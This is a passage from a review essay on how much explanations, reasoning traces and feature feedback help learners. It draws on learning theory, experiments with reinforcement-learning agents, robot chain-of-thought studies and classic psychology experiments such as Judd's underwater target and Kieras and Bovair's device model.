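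As long as one of the candidates is fully correct, traces never increase the number of examples the learner needs. A rule can't survive more often when it has to match both the answer and the trace than when it has to match the answer alone, so *I*(ε) is always at least ε.

How much traces help depends on the task. Altabaa and colleagues simulated learning of finite-state machines, which read a string one symbol at a time, move between a few states according to a fixed table, and accept the string if they finish in a particular state. The trace is the list of states the machine passes through. For strings of ten symbols, theory predicted that traces would reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600, and in simulation the factor was between 100 and 1,000. The early part of each trace provided most of the information. On another task, where each new bit depended on the previous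 eight, the predicted factor was six and the measured one about five. The simulated learner chose at random among all the rules that fitted the data. Neural networks don't learn that way, so these figures can't be used to predict how much traces would help them.

Traces often take a lot of work to write, while plain answers can take little. If the learner gets γ plain examples for every traced one, the denominator becomes γε + *I*(ε). With 100 plain examples per traced one, the learner in the example above needs six traced examples and 600 plain ones, instead of 15 traced ones.

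Traces matter most when the reasoning is long. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, studied learners that have to imitate a process that writes one token at a time for *T* steps and gives the last token as its answer. They assume that the set of candidates has finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many inputs the candidates can label in every possible way. When the learner sees the full traces, the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on *T*. The best earlier bound grew with the logarithm of *T*. When the learner sees only the answers, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to *T*, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the candidates. In the worst case, a thousand steps of hidden reasoning can therefore take about a thousand times as many examples as one step. Hanneke and colleagues count examples,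 not tokens, so their count leaves out the work of writing all *T* steps of each trace.

There is also a limit to how many examples traces can save. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that if a learner needs *n* examples with traces of *M* binary tokens to get its error down to ε/24, then a learner given only answers needs at most (40*M*/ε) × (1 + *n*) examples to reach ε. This bound can be huge, but it is finite, so where the test resembles the training, anything that can be learned from traces can also be learned from enough answers alone.

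### From training inputs to unseen ones

The position changes when the test inputs come from somewhere else. In an appendix, Altabaa and colleagues adapt their measure to this case by changing one part of the definition. A bad rule is now one that gets more than a fraction ε of the *test* inputs wrong, while the probability of a match still refers to the *training* inputs:

*I*(train → test, ε) = the lowest value of −log *P*(same answer and same trace on a training input), over all rules that get more than ε of the test inputs wrong

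The proof goes through as before, and the bound on *m* has the same form with this quantity at the bottom.

With answers alone, the quantity can be zero. Suppose that in every training patch the spotted mushrooms are the red ones, so "take spotted ones" and "take red ones" always lead to the same pick. The probability of a match is then 1, so the quantity is −log 1 = 0 and the bound on *m* is infinite. No number of demonstrations from these patches can distinguish the two rules, even if they lead to different picks elsewhere. If the guide adds "because it's spotted", one example is enough to rule out "take red ones". Even if the guide gives a reason at only one patch in ten, chosen at random, the chance of hearing no reason in 29 patches is less than 5%.

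The strongest formal argument for teaching reasons is that a reason can supply information about unseen states that no number of examples from the same source would. In familiar states, a reason only reduces the number of examples needed, though perhaps by a great many. The measure also explains why scattering the coins in CoinRun worked without any reasons. Varied levels made the wrong rule give wrong answers during training, which also raises the measured quantity.

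Traces aren't guaranteed to be informative here, because the rule that *I* is at least ε holds only when training and test inputs come from the same source. For example, a guide who explains every pick with "because it's a good one" provides a trace, but that explanation fits the rule "take red ones" equally well, so it still provides zero information.

A trace of the states a finite-state machine passes through can distinguish machines that give the same answers on every training string. For example, one machine never leaves its starting state and accepts every string. Another switches between two states at every symbol and accepts only strings of even length. If all the training strings have ten symbols, both machines accept all of them, but they disagree on every string of eleven symbols. Their traces differ from the first symbol onwards.

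The argument extends to all such machines. Each machine is defined by a table that lists the next state for each combination of state and symbol. Suppose the alphabet has *A* symbols and every state the machine can reach is at most ℓ symbols from the start. A random string then has a probability of at least 1/*A*^(ℓ+1) of taking a shortest path to any given entry in the table. If a candidate has that entry wrong, its trace will differ. The information is therefore at least 1/*A*^(ℓ+1), regardless of the test strings and their length.

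A machine with four states and two symbols has 65,536 possible tables, and every reachable state is at most three symbols from the start. The information, meaning the chance that one traced string rules out a given wrong machine, is at least 1/16. With 95% probability, 226 traced strings of ten symbols are therefore enough to find a machine that is right on every string, including strings a million symbols long. The result extends to long strings because they use the same table entries as short ones. If an unseen state needs a step that never occurs in training, the traces cannot show that step.

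### When reasons are useless or harmful

All these results assume that the learner's answers and traces come from the same rule. Altabaa and colleagues consider the case where they don't. Suppose each candidate has one part that produces answers and another that produces traces, and the set *H* contains every combination of the two. Then for every wrong way of answering, some candidate answers that way and still writes perfect traces. The traces can't rule that candidate out, so they add no information beyond what the answers provide.

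The consequences are worst in unseen states. A novice who says "spotted" but chooses by redness says and does the same things as the guide at every training patch, so the reason no longer rules anything out. This can happen in a neural network with separate outputs for actions and explanations, like Lampinen and colleagues' agent, but not in a finite-state machine, where the last state in the trace determines the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a language model that correctly answered 82% of familiar problems while every trace it wrote belonged to a different problem.

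Reasons can also do harm if the learner cannot reproduce them. Suppose the guide explains every pick by smell, and the learner is a robot with a camera and no sense of smell. It could learn to pick well by sight alone. But if it looks for the rule with the fewest errors, and getting either the pick or the reason wrong counts as an error, then every rule it can represent fails on every example. Good and bad ways of picking tie, and the learner may adopt any of them. A learner that ignored the reasons would have had the usual guarantee.

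For such cases Altabaa and colleagues replace *I*(ε) with a measure of how much worse a bad rule must do than the best available rule on answers and traces together. For the robot this measure is zero. When it is positive but small, the number of examples in the bound grows with the inverse of its square, so traces that the learner can only partly fit may not be worth using. They suggest looking for methods that balance fitting the traces against getting the answers right. The robot's trouble comes from treating the reason as something to reproduce, and a learner that could tell which reasons it could not reproduce could leave them out.

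### Naming the feature that matters

A teacher can help a great deal with much less than a full trace. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) builds on a 2018 protocol in which the learner predicts a label for a new case and points to an earlier case with that label as its justification. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and names a single feature that separates the two cases. For example, if the learner calls a horse a zebra and points to an earlier zebra, the teacher replies that it's a horse because it has no stripes.

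Feature feedback can reduce a learner's mistakes from infinitely many to one. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives an example in which every case is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and the label is the digit at one fixed but unknown position. If the learner sees only labels, an opponent who chooses the cases can make it wrong every time. The opponent always picks a sequence with zeros at infinitely many of the positions that could still determine the label and ones at infinitely many others, so infinitely many possible positions remain whichever label is correct. With feature feedback, the learner answers 0 and points to the all-zero sequence until its first mistake, when the teacher has to name the position that determines the label, and it makes no mistakes after that.

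But the feature must carry information. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that if the teacher only ever says "this case is different because it is this case", the learner makes exactly as many mistakes as it would from labels alone.

The 2018 protocol assumes that the cases fall into *m* groups, each with a single label, and that one feature separates any two groups with different labels. The learner keeps a rule for each group it has found and adds a condition whenever the teacher corrects it. Suppose it has seen a halibut and then calls a dolphin a fish. The teacher explains that a halibut has gills and a dolphin doesn't, and the learner adds "has gills" to its rule for fish. Each of the other groups can add at most one condition to a rule, so the learner makes at most about *m*² mistakes. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features, which may be infinite. Dasgupta and Sabato prove that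 no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

Teachers make errors, and some cases, such as the platypus, don't fit simple rules. One response is to treat every exception as correct and add groups to accommodate it. Dasgupta and Sabato show that each exception may require as many extra groups as there are features. With five exceptions and 1,000 features, ten groups could become 5,010, raising the bound on mistakes from about 100 to about 25 million.

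Their own method is more cautious, adding a condition only when more cases support it than exceptions alone could account for. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives a simpler and better method. The learner accepts each condition at once but deletes any rule that collects *m* conditions, since a sound rule can have at most *m* − 1. Sabato also gives a method for tasks in which every group has its own label, which makes it easier to find the rule that needs correcting. The table shows the maximum number of mistakes each method can make with ten groups, except in the last column, which shows the maximum on average.

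| Teacher errors | Dasgupta and Sabato* | Sabato | Sabato, one label per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 | 180 |
| 5 | 915 | 140 | 210 |
| 50 | 30,660 | 590 | 480 |

\* If all the errors could involve the same feature.

Each teacher error can still cause up to ten extra mistakes in the middle column and six in the last. Bar Oz and colleagues proved that no general method can do better for every kind of teacher. Let *d* be the number of mistakes that the best learner makes when the teacher makes no errors. With *k* teacher errors, a learner that starts over whenever it has made more than *d* mistakes will make at most (*k* + 1)*d* + *k* mistakes. For some tasks, no learner can guarantee fewer than (*k* + 1)*d* − *k* − 2. If *d* is 10 and *k* is 100, the lowest possible guarantee for such a task is between 908 and 1,110 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labels, a learner would make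 100 mistakes plus a small multiple of 42 on a task with the same *d*.

The hard tasks are artificial. Each feature that the teacher names is one piece of a code, and the learner can work out the correct rule from *d* pieces but learns nothing from fewer. If the teacher mislabels a case and the learner then uses it for comparison, all the features the teacher names after that are worthless, but the learner can't discover this until it has made *d* more mistakes. Errors do less damage in the group model.

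Reasons can also reduce *d* so much that the extra sensitivity hardly matters. In the task with infinite sequences, *d* is 1 with feature feedback, so the learner makes at most 2*k* + 1 mistakes if the teacher makes *k* errors. With labels alone, there is no limit on the learner's mistakes, even if the teacher is always right.

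## Experiments with agents that learn to act in simulated worlds

The results from learning theory describe learners that adopt any rule that fits their data. Neural networks are more likely to learn some rules than others, and a network that acts also affects which states it encounters next. Finding out whether reasons help such an agent therefore takes experiments. The failure that reasons would have to prevent is well documented.

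### A copied driver learns the wrong cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two identical networks that learn to drive by copying recordings of a human driver. The first sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

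This is causal confusion, in which the learner mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. Extra information makes the problem worse by adding more false causes. Testing the network on further recordings doesn't reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking occur together there too.

De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in two control tasks and three Atari games by showing the learner the expert's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. Experts often repeat their last action, so copying it predicts their next one well. Learners that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as learners that didn't, or never performed as well. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than the other learners did, but scored lower when playing.

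De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that saw where the car had recently been predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one that didn't. But when driving, the network with this history covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other, and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4, although the collision counts varied a lot.

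As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues first train a single network to act under every possible choice of which inputs to ignore. They then either let different versions act and keep the one that earns the most reward, or ask the expert about states where the versions disagree. In the two control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to find the true causes. Both methods choose between versions using information from outside the recordings. A driver who said "I'm braking because of the pedestrian" could in principle supply that information in one sentence, but the researchers did not test this.

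Causal confusion remains a problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases, including cars that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed its own fix or an expert available to help, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. Some fixes work well where they apply. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations* (2025) tested a modified learner by putting six irrelevant cubes in the same places in every demonstration and changing them at test. The learner still succeeded in 82% to 96% of trials, depending on the change.

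### The odd-one-out task

The clearest controlled test of explanations is the 2022 study by Lampinen and colleagues, in which agents had to find the odd one out among four objects. In the two-dimensional version, the objects differ in colour, shape, texture and position. One object is unique in one of these respects, such as being the only green one, while in every other respect the features come in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons. An agent that has seen one triangle and two pentagons can't tell whether the triangle is unique until it checks the fourth object. The three-dimensional version replaces shape with size and gives the agent a first-person view, so it often has to compare objects from memory.

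The agents learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They received a reward of 1 for picking the right object and 0 otherwise. During training, a program also generated descriptions and rationales. When the agent stood next to an object, it received a description of that object, such as "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent made a choice, it received a rationale, which gave the reason for the result, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped".

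The agent had to predict these texts, and training minimised

total loss = loss for acting + λ × loss for predicting the text

with λ at about 0.03 in the basic tasks. The loss for predicting the text has the same form as the loss in behaviour cloning, with words in place of actions. Both losses adjust the same vision and memory networks, but nothing tells the agent to use what it learns from the text when it chooses.

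In two dimensions, agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91% of the time, against 62% for agents trained without them. In three dimensions, agents trained with explanations chose correctly 93% of the time and those trained without them 30%, where guessing would give 25%. In two dimensions, the agents trained without explanations learned to solve episodes where position mattered and some where colour mattered, but learned almost nothing about shape or texture. When Lampinen and colleagues used only episodes in which position or colour mattered, agents trained without explanations learned as fast as those trained with them.

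These scores mostly show that explanations helped the agents learn a hard task. Generalisation required a different test.

### Separating colour, shape and texture

For this test, Lampinen and colleagues made the training examples ambiguous on purpose. Three of the four objects looked the same, and the fourth differed in colour, shape and texture. The agent was rewarded for picking the fourth. The rules "pick the odd colour", "pick the odd shape" and "pick the odd texture" all earned full reward, so the reward gave the agent no reason to prefer one rule over another.

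At test, the odd colour, odd shape and odd texture were split across three objects, and the fourth object was ordinary in every respect. Agents trained without explanations picked the object with the odd colour 55% of the time, the odd shape 24% and the odd texture 15%. This reflects the networks' default bias, since colour is the easiest of the three features for them to learn.

Other agents trained on the same ambiguous episodes but also predicted explanations that mentioned only one feature. Agents with explanations about colour picked the odd colour in 95% of tests, and those with explanations about shape picked the odd shape in 87%. Agents with explanations about texture picked the odd texture in 86% of tests, compared with 15% without explanations, even though the same choices earned reward in both cases.

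This result is stronger than the theory guaranteed. The agent could have cited texture in its explanations while still choosing by colour, but the explanation and choice outputs shared enough of the network for the explanations to affect the choices.

The agents could learn what the words meant because the features were only partly confounded. The odd object always differed in all three respects, but it might be a red triangle in one episode and a blue triangle in another. Over many episodes, the word "triangle" therefore consistently matched a shape but not a colour. If every triangle had been red, the agent could not have learned from predicting "triangle" whether to attend to shape or colour.

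The experiment also shows that a wrong explanation could easily mislead an agent. All three kinds of explanation fitted the rewards equally well, and the agents followed whichever one they got. If a teacher wanted the agent to go by shape but talked about texture, the agent would go by texture. The teacher couldn't detect the mistake from the training scores, because they would still be perfect.

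### Learning to find out what matters

In a harder task, the feature that determined the reward changed from episode to episode, and the agent had to discover it by experiment. Each episode had four trials. In the first three, the agent had a magic wand that could change the colour, shape or texture of one object. For example, it could make an object unique in colour, pick it up and see whether that earned a reward. In the fourth trial, which was worth ten times as much, the agent had no wand. It had to use what it had learned to choose between an object with an odd colour, one with an odd shape and one with an odd texture.

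The experiments were easy when all four objects started out the same, because the agent could make one unique by changing it and then pick it up. They were harder when the features came in pairs. With two red and two blue objects, turning a red one blue leaves the other red one unique, so the agent has to change one object and pick up a different one.

Agents trained with explanations got 97% right on the easy version and 91% on the hard one. Agents trained without explanations stayed at about 24% on both, no better than guessing. The explanations in training named the feature that mattered in that episode. But the agents only predicted this text and never read it, so they still had to run the experiments themselves.

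### What makes an explanation useful

Lampinen and colleagues ran several controls, mostly in the two-dimensional world, to check whether the gain came from something other than the reasons, such as the extra training signal.

Some agents received explanations drawn at random from all possible ones, to test whether predicting any structured text would help. These explanations had no benefit. Agents whose explanations were true of the objects in the room but ignored what the agent was doing learned the basic task more slowly. They did not learn the experimenting task at all, where explanations were useful only if they concerned the agent's own choices.

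The amount of information was not decisive either. All the main agents in the two-dimensional world, with or without explanations, had to reconstruct the image they saw, which provides far more information at each step than a sentence does. Agents with only reconstruction failed to master the task, while those with explanations did well even without reconstruction.

Another control replaced explanations with behavioural teaching. In half of the episodes, an agent received an instruction such as "red" and a reward for choosing the red object. This taught it about colours, shapes and textures, but it learned the odd-one-out task no faster than an agent without these lessons.

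Agents benefited less from predicting explanations when they also received those explanations as input. An agent that is given the explanation can copy it to the output without learning anything about the objects.

In the three-dimensional tasks, descriptions of objects accounted for most of the improvement, perhaps because they helped the agent store what it had seen. On the hard experimenting task, only agents that got reasons for their results learned anything, although adding descriptions helped them further.

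The main comparisons in these experiments used only three to five random seeds, and some controls used two. The largest differences are far bigger than the spread between seeds, but the smaller ones are less certain. The language was also artificial. A program with full knowledge of the task filled in fixed templates, and the agents saw similar sentences over and over. A human teacher would make mistakes, vary the wording and tire before producing as many sentences.

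### Copying an expert, with and without the reasons

Those agents learned from rewards, so the study didn't compare explanations with demonstrations. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison with the same magic-wand task. Its agents learned by behaviour cloning from an expert program that tried colour, shape and texture in turn and then used what it had found. Some agents also predicted explanations of the expert's results, while others only copied the actions.

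This experiment is close to ideal for testing whether learning the reasons helps an agent in situations it never saw. The first test used combinations of features that were absent from training. The second used episodes in which all three features started in the harder paired arrangement, whereas at most two had started that way in training. Agents that predicted explanations did well on both tests, and agents that only copied did significantly worse.

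However, the copying agents were also worse on the training tasks, which may explain much of their trouble on the new ones. The explanations clearly helped agents learn from demonstrations, but this comparison can't show how much they improved generalisation beyond that. The comparison also had only three seeds per condition.

The ambiguous-feature test is more informative about generalisation. Lampinen and colleagues repeated it in 2023 with agents that copied an expert, and these agents also relied on whichever feature their explanations had mentioned. Explanations can therefore determine what an agent learns from ambiguous examples even when it doesn't act for itself in training.

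Another experiment in the same study tested how well an agent generalises from demonstrations without any reasons. Each episode had five variables, A to E, connected by a new set of causes and effects. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected. It then got a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and changed whichever variable would achieve this best. In training, D never affected E, even indirectly, but at test, changing D was the best way to increase E.

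Agents that had only copied the expert came close to the best possible reward when they could run their own experiments first, but did much worse when they could only watch the variables. The main agents had seen 1,277 different arrangements of causes in training. Agents trained on 428 generalised less well, and those trained on 195 did poorly.

So demonstrations can help a learner with new causes if they show it how to find out what causes what. Explanations made more difference in the odd-one-out world, where the agent sees pixels and has to work out which relations between objects matter. In the five-variable world, the agent sees the variables as numbers, so it already has much of the information an explanation might provide.

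### Agents that read the rules

Predicting explanations during training can only teach an agent things that stay true. If the rules change from one episode to the next, the agent has to read about them during each episode. Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019) built a game that requires this, *RTFM* (Read to Fight Monsters).

The agent gets a goal such as "Defeat the Order of the Forest" and a document listing which monsters belong to which team and which weapons work against which elements. Suppose the room contains a fire goblin, a poison bat and two weapons. The agent has to find out from the document that goblins belong to the Order of the Forest and that "fanatical" weapons beat fire. It then has to pick up the fanatical sword, avoid the bat and attack the goblin. Attacking the wrong monster, or the right one with the wrong weapon, loses the game.

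The document used for teaching is a set of descriptions. The facts are drawn anew for each game, and the test games used no assignment of monsters, teams, weapons and elements that had appeared in training.

In the simplest version, Zhong and colleagues' agent won 84% of training games and 83% of games with new rules. It won 66% of games that had both new rules and a larger map. Memorised rules would not have helped in the new games, so the nearly equal scores show that the agent was using the document. Results varied widely between training runs, with a spread of about 21 percentage points on the smaller map.

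The agent needed a suitable design and gradual training as well as access to the text. An earlier design given the same documents won 49% of games with new rules, and a simpler one won 25%. The successful agent repeatedly combined the goal, the document and the view of the room, so that each could affect how it processed the others. In the full version, with moving monsters, larger teams and more natural language, agents trained from scratch won 23% of games, while those trained on simpler versions first won 65%.

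This fits with the failure of explanations given as input in the odd-one-out task. There, an agent could learn to succeed without the explanations and would not have them later, so it had little reason to use them. In RTFM, the document contains facts that the agent needs to win and can't get anywhere else in time. Text given as input works when the agent needs it to choose an action and has learned to read it.

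### Robots that write reasons before they move

More recent work starts with models already trained on language. A vision-language-action model is a network that developers train on images and text, then fine-tune to output robot movements. It usually maps the camera image and the instruction directly to a movement. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such a model to write out its reasoning before it outputs a movement.

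For a task such as putting a carrot in a bowl, the robot writes a plan, the current step and the next movement, with short reasons such as "the bowl is to the right of the robot". It then writes the positions of its gripper and the objects in view before moving. Other AI models located the objects, the robot's recorded motion gave the movements, and a language model, rather than a human demonstrator, wrote a plan and reasons to fit them.

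Zawalski and colleagues compared this robot with one built from the same model and trained on the same demonstrations, but without the reasoning. A third wrote only about the steps of the task, not about movements or positions. They tested each in 314 trials on a real robot arm. The table gives success rates for some of the tasks with the familiar camera view, and for all tasks with both views.

| Task | No reasoning | Task steps only | Full reasoning |
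|---|---|---|---|
| Put the carrot on the plate (familiar) | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wipe the plate or pan (familiar) | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| Move the mushroom to an unfamiliar object | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Put the mushroom in a tall cup (unfamiliar) | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Put the edible object in the bowl (new instruction) | 25% | 25% | 88% |
| All tasks, familiar view | 44% | 48% | 66% |
| All tasks, unfamiliar view | 30% | 48% | 64% |

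The benefit was largest in situations unlike the training data, though the tall cup was an exception. The robot's actions depended on what it wrote. In one trial it labelled a hammer as a screwdriver and then reached for the hammer. The robot succeeded much more often on the hardest tasks when a person corrected it once during the task and a language model rewrote the robot's reasoning to match.

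This doesn't show whether the robot did better because it had learned from the reasons or because it wrote them before each move. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) separated these two explanations by training robots in several ways and comparing each with a robot trained without reasoning. They used LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and more varied tasks on a real robot arm.

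On the simulated tasks, the robot that always reasoned before moving succeeded 90.8% of the time. Another robot was trained on the same reasons, but with the reasoning left out of some examples so that it could also act without it. This robot succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing out any reasoning, so almost all of the benefit came from training on the reasons.

Extra computation didn't explain the gain, because replacing the reasons with meaningless tokens lowered success by 3.8 points. Showing the robot the reasons during training without requiring it to write them raised success by 2.9 points, and training it first on reasons alone and then on actions alone raised success by 5.4 points.

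Training the robot on a mix of separate examples of reasons and actions raised success by only 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that the robot learned the two with largely separate parts of its network, so the reasons had little effect on its actions. Lampinen and colleagues' agents avoided this problem, probably because they had to explain the situation they were acting in.

On the real arm, writing the reasons at run time did improve performance. The robot that always reasoned did best, and the one trained with reasoning sometimes left out did better when allowed to reason. Without reasoning, it more often picked the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 90 simulated tasks are narrow enough for a robot to absorb all the reasons in training, while more varied tasks keep requiring new ones. On comparable hardware, reasoning before every movement makes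 the robot several times slower.

### Larger robot experiments in 2026

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a much larger test, with reasoning for 978,743 recorded robot runs. The resulting model, ERVLA, learns from the reasoning during training but doesn't write any when it acts. The researchers also trained a version in the same way but without the reasoning. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, layout and other details of familiar tasks, ERVLA succeeded 86.9% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the version trained without reasoning.

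A second benchmark, VLABench, has familiar tasks as well as several kinds of unfamiliar ones, so it can show where the benefit lies.

| VLABench tasks | Trained without reasoning | Trained with reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 52.6% | 69.7% | 17.1 |
| New categories of object | 34.8% | 47.0% | 12.2 |
| Common sense | 38.8% | 44.0% | 5.2 |
| Instructions that need interpretation | 44.2% | 58.0% | 13.8 |
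| New textures | 34.0% | 47.4% | 13.4 |

Training with reasoning helped on every kind of task, but it helped most on the familiar ones. This is good evidence that reasoning improves a robot's performance, but weaker evidence that it helps especially in unseen states. The benefit also depended on an extra training task, in which ERVLA predicts several possible movements and scores them. Without that task, a version with reasoning scored 61.9% on LIBERO-Plus, less than the version with the extra task but no reasoning.

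The same researchers tested which parts of the reasoning mattered, using a simpler model that wrote its reasoning before acting. Without reasoning, the model succeeded on 19.0% of VLABench tasks. Adding just one of the goal, the plan, the current step or the written justification lowered this by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Adding only the next movement in words raised it by 4.1 points, and adding only the gripper's path raised it by 4.8. The movement and the justification together raised it by 5.2 points, and all the parts together raised it by 8.2.

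Much of what robotics researchers call reasoning is therefore not a reason in the sense used here. "Move left" is an instruction, even if the robot writes it for itself. The justification did not help on its own, and adding it to the movement improved the result by only about one point, which could be noise. The evidence from robots supports teaching intermediate steps that connect a goal to a movement, but we can learn much less from it about the value of explaining why the movement is right.

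Inaccurate labels did more harm than missing ones. When the simpler model was first trained on a large set of recordings labelled by other AI models, adding object positions, which were often unreliable, lowered its score by 6.1 points. Leaving the reasoning out of some training examples reduced that drop to 1.0 point. Adding more recordings with full reasoning also made this model worse, because any error in its written reasoning affected its next movement. ERVLA kept improving with more data because it learned from the reasoning without having to write it before each move.

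## Experiments with human teachers and learners

The simulated agents and robots needed thousands of explanations, while a person can often use a reason after hearing it once. Psychologists have studied how much hearing a reason helps since at least 1908, when Charles Judd described an experiment in which boys threw darts at an underwater target.

### Aiming at a target under water

Light bends as it leaves water, so anyone who aims at where an underwater target appears to be will miss. Judd gave one group of boys a full explanation of this. A second group, whom their teachers judged about equally bright, only practised. At first, with the target under twelve inches of water, the two groups did about equally well. Judd then reduced the depth to four inches. The boys who had only practised were confused and kept making large errors, while those who knew the theory adjusted quickly.

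We would expect this if reasons help mainly in situations the learner hasn't seen. But Judd published no scores, and didn't report how many boys took part or what the explanation contained.

Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder took up the question again in 1941, in *Transfer of Training in Learning to Hit a Submerged Target*. Darts bounced off the water and flew unpredictably, so they gave their 90 boys, aged about 14, an air gun instead. Each boy fired at a target under six inches of water until he hit it three times in a row, then did the same at two inches. The target appeared about three inches from its true position at the six-inch depth and about one inch from it at the two-inch depth. A shot counted only if it landed within 0.7 inches of the centre, so a boy who kept the correction that worked at six inches would miss at two.

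Thirty boys got no explanation, and thirty read a short account of refraction with a diagram of a rock in a lake. The other thirty read the same account plus a sentence saying that the deeper the lake, the farther the rock is from its image. The table shows the average number of shots the boys needed to master each depth.

| | Six inches | Two inches | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 | 3.07 |
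| Explanation | 8.50 | 5.37 | 3.13 |
| Explanation and sentence about depth | 7.73 | 4.63 | 3.10 |

Boys given the fuller explanation were 1.37 shots ahead of the uninstructed boys at the first depth and 1.40 ahead at the second, so the explanation gave them a steady lead but no extra help when the depth changed. This supports a weaker claim than the one Hendrickson and Schroeder made, which was that theory had helped the boys adapt, as Judd had also concluded. Only the lead of 1.40 is clear, given how much individual boys varied. The sentence about depth made as much difference before the depth changed as after it, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

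The two experiments may disagree because Judd's boys threw darts. They had to learn how to throw as well as where to aim, and poor throwing could have hidden the benefit of theory at twelve inches. With the air gun, the only real problem was where to aim.

### Operating a device by rote or with a model

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983; journal article 1984) reports a smaller but more detailed comparison. The device was a panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four lights, and the goal was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

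Half of the participants learned the procedures by rote. The other half first learned how the device worked. The device was supposedly the phaser control of the starship Enterprise, from *Star Trek*. Power flowed through an energy booster into two accumulators, and the knob and buttons sent energy from one of them to the phasers.

People who knew this learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group. More than half of the time saved came from the first two procedures in which an accumulator had failed and the operator had to switch to the other. Switching is obvious to someone who knows that there are two accumulators, but to someone learning by rote it is an arbitrary string of extra steps. However, learning the model took 1,141 seconds and saved only about 760 over the ten procedures, so the rote group finished sooner overall.

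After a week, the model group got 79% of trials right and the rote group 71%. The gap was wider for actions that nobody had taught. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made four of the procedures wasteful. For example, if the booster's light stays off when the power comes on, nothing further along can work, so the operator can report a fault at once. But the procedure they taught had the operator go through the whole firing sequence first. A week later, the model group took a short cut in 48% of the trials that allowed one, and the rote group in 16%. On the first day, when the experimenters asked for short cuts, the rote group's accuracy had fallen from 70% to about 60%, while the model group's had barely changed.

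In a second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures for themselves. The five who knew how the device worked needed 7.4 actions on average to make the light flash for the first time, and the minimum for their route was seven. Four of the other five began with a route that takes only five actions, but they needed 26 on average. Both groups ended up with equally good procedures. This shows that knowing how a device works can replace trial and error in unseen states. It doesn't show that this knowledge works better than demonstrations, because the comparison group had learned nothing beforehand.

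Knowing how the device worked also led to some mistakes. The model group made fewer errors overall, but about 49 times its members gave up without pressing the firing button because they wrongly believed the device could not work. The rote group made this error 15 times.

Another mistake shows that people may not use a reason they have. When the main accumulator's light is on but the phasers don't fire, the phasers themselves must be broken, so trying the second accumulator is pointless. The model group had enough information to work this out, but after a week only 11% of them got it right, compared with 21% of the rote group. Most people in both groups had picked up the habit of trying one accumulator and then the other, as they had in the other procedures.

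Kieras, in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, concluded from later work that a mental model of a device helps because people can infer the exact operating steps from it. Information about the system's overall function, or the principles behind it, was not important. An operator needs to know that the knob selects an accumulator, and gains little from knowing what a phaser is for or how an accumulator stores energy. A true and deep reason may therefore not help a learner who can't infer from it what to do.

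### What people choose to say

Sumers and colleagues tested their mushroom model by letting people choose what the learners would hear, whereas the researchers chose in the experiments above. Ninety-nine people each guided 28 simulated tourists. For each tourist, the guide chose an instruction or a description from a menu, which gave 2,772 remarks in total. Each tourist visited one patch that the guide could see, then zero, one or three that the guide could not see. The horizon, or total number of patches visited, was therefore 1, 2 or 4.

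People preferred instructions when the tourist had one decision to make and descriptions when there were more. They gave 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions, and more than nine in ten people used both. Their choices changed much more when the horizon increased from one decision to two than from two to four. They seem to have cared more about whether the tourist would be alone at all than about for how long.

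The experiment made it unusually easy for the guides to see the advantage of describing. They had read that a tourist would pick at random if the mushroom they had been told to pick was missing, and that descriptions gave general information about kinds of mushrooms. Outside the laboratory, teachers have to work out for themselves how their advice will fail.

The tourists were computer models, so the results concern human teachers and not human learners. A tourist who took the remarks literally earned 0.79 per later patch, and one who also inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking earned 0.94. That inference raised the reward from an instruction by 0.42 on average and lowered the reward from a description by 0.07, because it led the tourist to doubt descriptions that were nearly always true.

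### When the teacher can't see the features

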